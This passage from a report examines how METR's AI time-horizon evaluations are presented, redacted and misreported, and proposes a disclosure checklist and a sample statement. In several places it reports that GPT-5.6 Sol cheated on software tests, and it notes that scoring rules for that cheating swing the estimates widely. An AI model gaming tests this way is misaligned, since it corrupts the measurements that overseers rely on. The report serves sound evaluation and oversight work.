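Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is reasonable for methods that competitors could copy, but weaker for evidence that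 would reveal little about how to copy them. Outsiders can't tell from the published version how much of the missing material falls into each group.

Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". METR largely concedes this, writing that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal, given what is at stake. The redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. So even a reader who completely trusts METR's honesty can't tell whether another competent team would have reached the same conclusion.

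Company auditors also give opinions on records that investors never see. Investors can rely on more than the auditors' reputation, because auditors follow detailed standards and regulators in many countries inspect their work. Standards for AI evaluation are at an earlier stage. In its progress report for November 2025, METR (2025) mentions two that its staff contributed to. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose to show that their own evaluations are rigorous, and at that time it focused on chemical and biological weapons.

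Even if a standard requires an evaluator to disclose its access terms, readers still can't check evidence they aren't allowed to see. A second evaluator could read the unredacted report and publish its own conclusion, which would at least test whether the first team's interpretation was unusual. thezvi suggests the US Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

Some of the findings will become easier to check without new access. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress within weeks. If the company releases the internal models that METR studied, others can test them and see whether the acceleration in AECI appears on benchmarks Anthropic did not choose.

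## Presenting the result so that readers keep its limits

Most people never open an evaluator's report. They see a number in a news article or a screenshot of a chart, often without its limits. METR's audience is unusually large. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over the time-horizon chart, and AI companies competing for higher scores. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph", as quoted by Derek Thompson.

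### How "at least 16 hours" changed in the retelling

METR reported an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that only five tasks were long enough to test it. The Decoder included both in its coverage, and said in its caption under METR's chart that the model was the first to fall in the unreliable range.

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, kept the warning about noise but changed the claim. It says the model completed some tasks that would take skilled people "roughly 16 hours". "Roughly" suggests a value close to 16 hours, which METR did not claim. A model can also complete some 16-hour tasks even when its 50% horizon is much shorter.

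Marcus writes that task length is "up to sixteen hours now", which presents a minimum as a maximum. He correctly notes that the chart requires only 50% success and covers only software, but he doesn't say that the true value could be well above or below 16 hours.

Other retellings misstate what the measure means for any model. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that AI is getting "twice as good" about every seven months, but it is the length of the tasks that doubles. For a model with a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on tasks as long as the old horizon from 50% to 60%.

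A misreported caveat can also mislead readers. In December 2025, The Decoder warned that METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5 "only covers 14 samples". The suite had 169 tasks, 14 of which took between one and four hours. A reader would conclude that the evidence was much weaker than it was.

### What became of Sol's three numbers

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and R&D World gave all three figures, along with METR's statement that none was a robust measurement. eWeek added that a time horizon does not measure how long a model can run continuously, and that the result does not establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work.

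Transformer gave only the two extreme figures and called the third estimate too uncertain to use. It compared the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* said the estimate "swings" between the extremes.

The coverage therefore preserved METR's disclaimer quite well, perhaps because the numbers differed too much to reduce to one, so articles reported the disagreement. By contrast, "at least 16 hours" contains a single number that is easy to repeat without its interval. This evidence is only a handful of articles, mostly from specialist outlets.

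Even so, some retellings are misleading. Transformer ranks Sol's 11.3 hours about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, although METR did not trust the figure. It also converts 270 hours, the least reliable of the three numbers, into nearly seven working weeks, which makes that number the easiest to remember.

Enterprise DNA presents METR's three estimates as one "range", as if they expressed the uncertainty of a single measurement. It says the top figure counts "some undetected cheating" as success, but METR can only rescore cheating it has detected. It also wrongly describes the horizon as how long the model can work independently. METR (2026) gave all three estimates in two dense sentences. A small table with the scoring rule beside each number would have been harder to misread.

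### The cut-off interval on METR's chart

David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter about the estimate for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee, who quotes him, found the model's interval of 5 to 66 hours by hovering over its dot on METR's page. Screenshots don't capture anything that appears only on hover, and Witkin notes that people have "posted and reposted to death" screenshots of the graph.

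In April 2026, critics on the forum LessWrong argued that the chart was misleading because its vertical axis ended below the upper limit for Opus 4.6. Readers couldn't see that, given the data, the model could be as much as a year ahead of the trend. The chart also cut off part of the longer side of the interval, since on a logarithmic axis the upper limit of 66 hours is about twice as far from the 12-hour estimate as the lower limit of 5.3 hours.

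A METR employee who posts as LawrenceC replied that the intervals are large but that differences between models are generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which the models share. LawrenceC thought the real fix was probably a better way to present the uncertainty, and also accepted that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately. That is more cautious than METR's results page, which listed the model's horizon as about 12 hours and, from May, the limit of reliable measurement as 16 hours.

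The critics and LawrenceC are partly talking about different things. The interval for a single model shows the uncertainty in its own horizon, and the critics are right that the chart hid much of it. LawrenceC's point is about comparisons between models. For those, METR could calculate the ratio of the new model's horizon to the previous best in each bootstrap draw, then publish the middle 95% of the ratios as an interval.

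The chart's axis should also reach the top of every interval. For a model above the reliable limit, an arrow starting at 16 hours could replace the dot. The warning about that limit should be inside the image so that it stays in screenshots.

Rounding the numbers would help too. METR published 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its first suite, but according to its January note on limitations, METR (2026), the note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. "About 5 hours" would have told readers just as much. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues helps people who read only headlines by stating in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

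### Putting a bound on a trend line

Lee points out that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Taken alone, these two estimates would imply a doubling every two months, about three times as fast as METR's long-run trend. Lee says nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

The problem is worse when one of the plotted points is a bound. METR's January table gives GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 243 days later, on 7 April 2026. The table below shows the doubling time between the two models for three Mythos Preview horizons consistent with METR's result, and when the horizon would reach 160 hours (four working weeks) at each pace.

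| Value plotted for Mythos Preview | Doubling time since GPT-5 | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (lower end of the interval) | 194 days | July 2028 |
| 16 hours | 112 days | April 2027 |
| 55 hours (upper end of the interval) | 62 days | July 2026 |

Going from 214 minutes to 16 hours is a 4.5-fold increase, or 2.17 doublings. Over 243 days, that is one doubling every 112 days. The predicted dates are two years apart. The earliest has already passed, but TH1.1 could not have tested that prediction because its longest task takes about 30 hours.

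This illustration uses only two points and is not an estimate of the pace of progress. GPT-5's figure also predates the March correction. With the largest reduction METR reported, 20%, GPT-5's horizon would be 171 minutes and the middle doubling time would be 98 days instead of 112. The doubling time also depends on which models are compared. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, it is about six months on METR's January figures.

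A better analysis fits a trend to many models and treats Mythos Preview as a censored result. Its contribution to the fit is then the probability that its estimate would exceed the limit:

P(above limit) = Φ((m − log₂ L)/s)

L is the limit in hours, m is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon the line predicts, and s is the typical scatter of models around the line, on the same log scale. Φ converts the distance between the prediction and the limit into a probability, assuming the scatter is normally distributed.

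Suppose models typically scatter around the trend by a factor of 1.5, so s is 0.58. A line that predicts 8 hours for April 2026 gives only a 4% chance of an estimate above 16 hours, so the result counts strongly against that line. The chance is 71% for a line that predicts 20 hours and 99% for one that predicts 40 hours, so the bound slightly favours the 40-hour line. If the analyst had plotted Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours, the 20-hour line would have fitted that point 11 times as well as the 40-hour line, and the estimated trend would have been too slow.

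### False precision and hidden progress

If an evaluator reports a firm number, readers may rank models and infer trends from differences that the test cannot measure. A lower bound avoids this but can hide a large advance. Suppose three successive models have time horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours, and an evaluator reports "at least 16 hours" for each. A chart of these results would look flat even though the horizon quadrupled. Someone using it to decide whether last year's safeguards are still good enough would miss the change.

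If an evaluator publishes nothing, other people publish their own estimates. Before METR had released any result for Mythos Preview, the critics on LessWrong posted an estimate, with a warning in capitals that it was not an actual score. In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reproduced a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates may be reasonable, but once people copy the chart, it is hard for readers to tell a measurement from an extrapolation.

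For an evaluator whose purpose is to warn about risk, hiding an advance is a worse error than false precision, which is also easier to reduce by rounding the estimate and showing its interval. An evaluator that publishes a bound should therefore also report how many long tasks the new model and the previous best model each solved.

### What the tasks leave out

Naam mainly objects that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in real work. Using figures companies published about their own research, he estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from capability-index scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

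Those ratios partly reflect the extrapolation. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's own chart as 4 hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from different definitions of human time. METR times newcomers, and in its small test, people who knew the code were 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, OpenAI would count the same job as a much shorter task.

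OpenAI published success rates for two lengths of task. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by drawing METR's curve through those rates and assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
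| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam also argues, based on 80% success, that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. The table shows the same slow growth at 80%, but the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests. The 80% figures are less reliable here because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The evidence that success on real work is low is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is growing slowly.

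OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The company measured its own agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Success also varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

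Confidence intervals for a time horizon do not account for this difference between test tasks and real work, even with more tasks of the same kind. Next to the number, the evaluator has to describe the kind of work tested.

### A checklist and a model statement

This report proposes the checklist and statement below, which are not an existing standard. METR already follows parts of this proposal. Its report on Sol opens with a note on independence, and its assessment of Anthropic opens with a summary of the redactions, so readers learn the access terms before the findings.

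| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Range of the test | The longest task, and the length above which results are unreliable |
| Bound | Whether it is the lower end of an interval or the limit of the test |
| Long tasks | How many there are, how many the model solved and how many have measured human times |
| Scoring rule | How cheating counts, and how the result changes under another rule |
| Not measured | Kinds of work, conditions and model versions that the test did not cover |
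| Access terms | What the developer provided, what it could remove or block, and whether it did |

The statement's first paragraph has to make sense on its own, because others are most likely to copy that part. A statement for an invented Model Q could read as follows.

> Our best estimate is that Model Q can complete half of all software tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, and perhaps longer ones. Our test can't measure reliably beyond that length. The true figure could be as low as 11 hours, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, and we can't give an upper limit. The test has 150 tasks that take people between one minute and 40 hours, but only six take more than 20 hours. Model Q solved 18 of the 24 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the best earlier model solved 13. We timed people on ten of those 24 tasks and estimated the length of the rest. We found cheating in 12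 of 900 runs and counted those runs as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the lower end of the interval to 13 hours. A program scores every task. We did not test open-ended research or work with other people, and we tested a version of the model from a month before its release. The developer gave us free access to the model. It could not change our conclusions, and although it could remove confidential information from this statement, it removed nothing.
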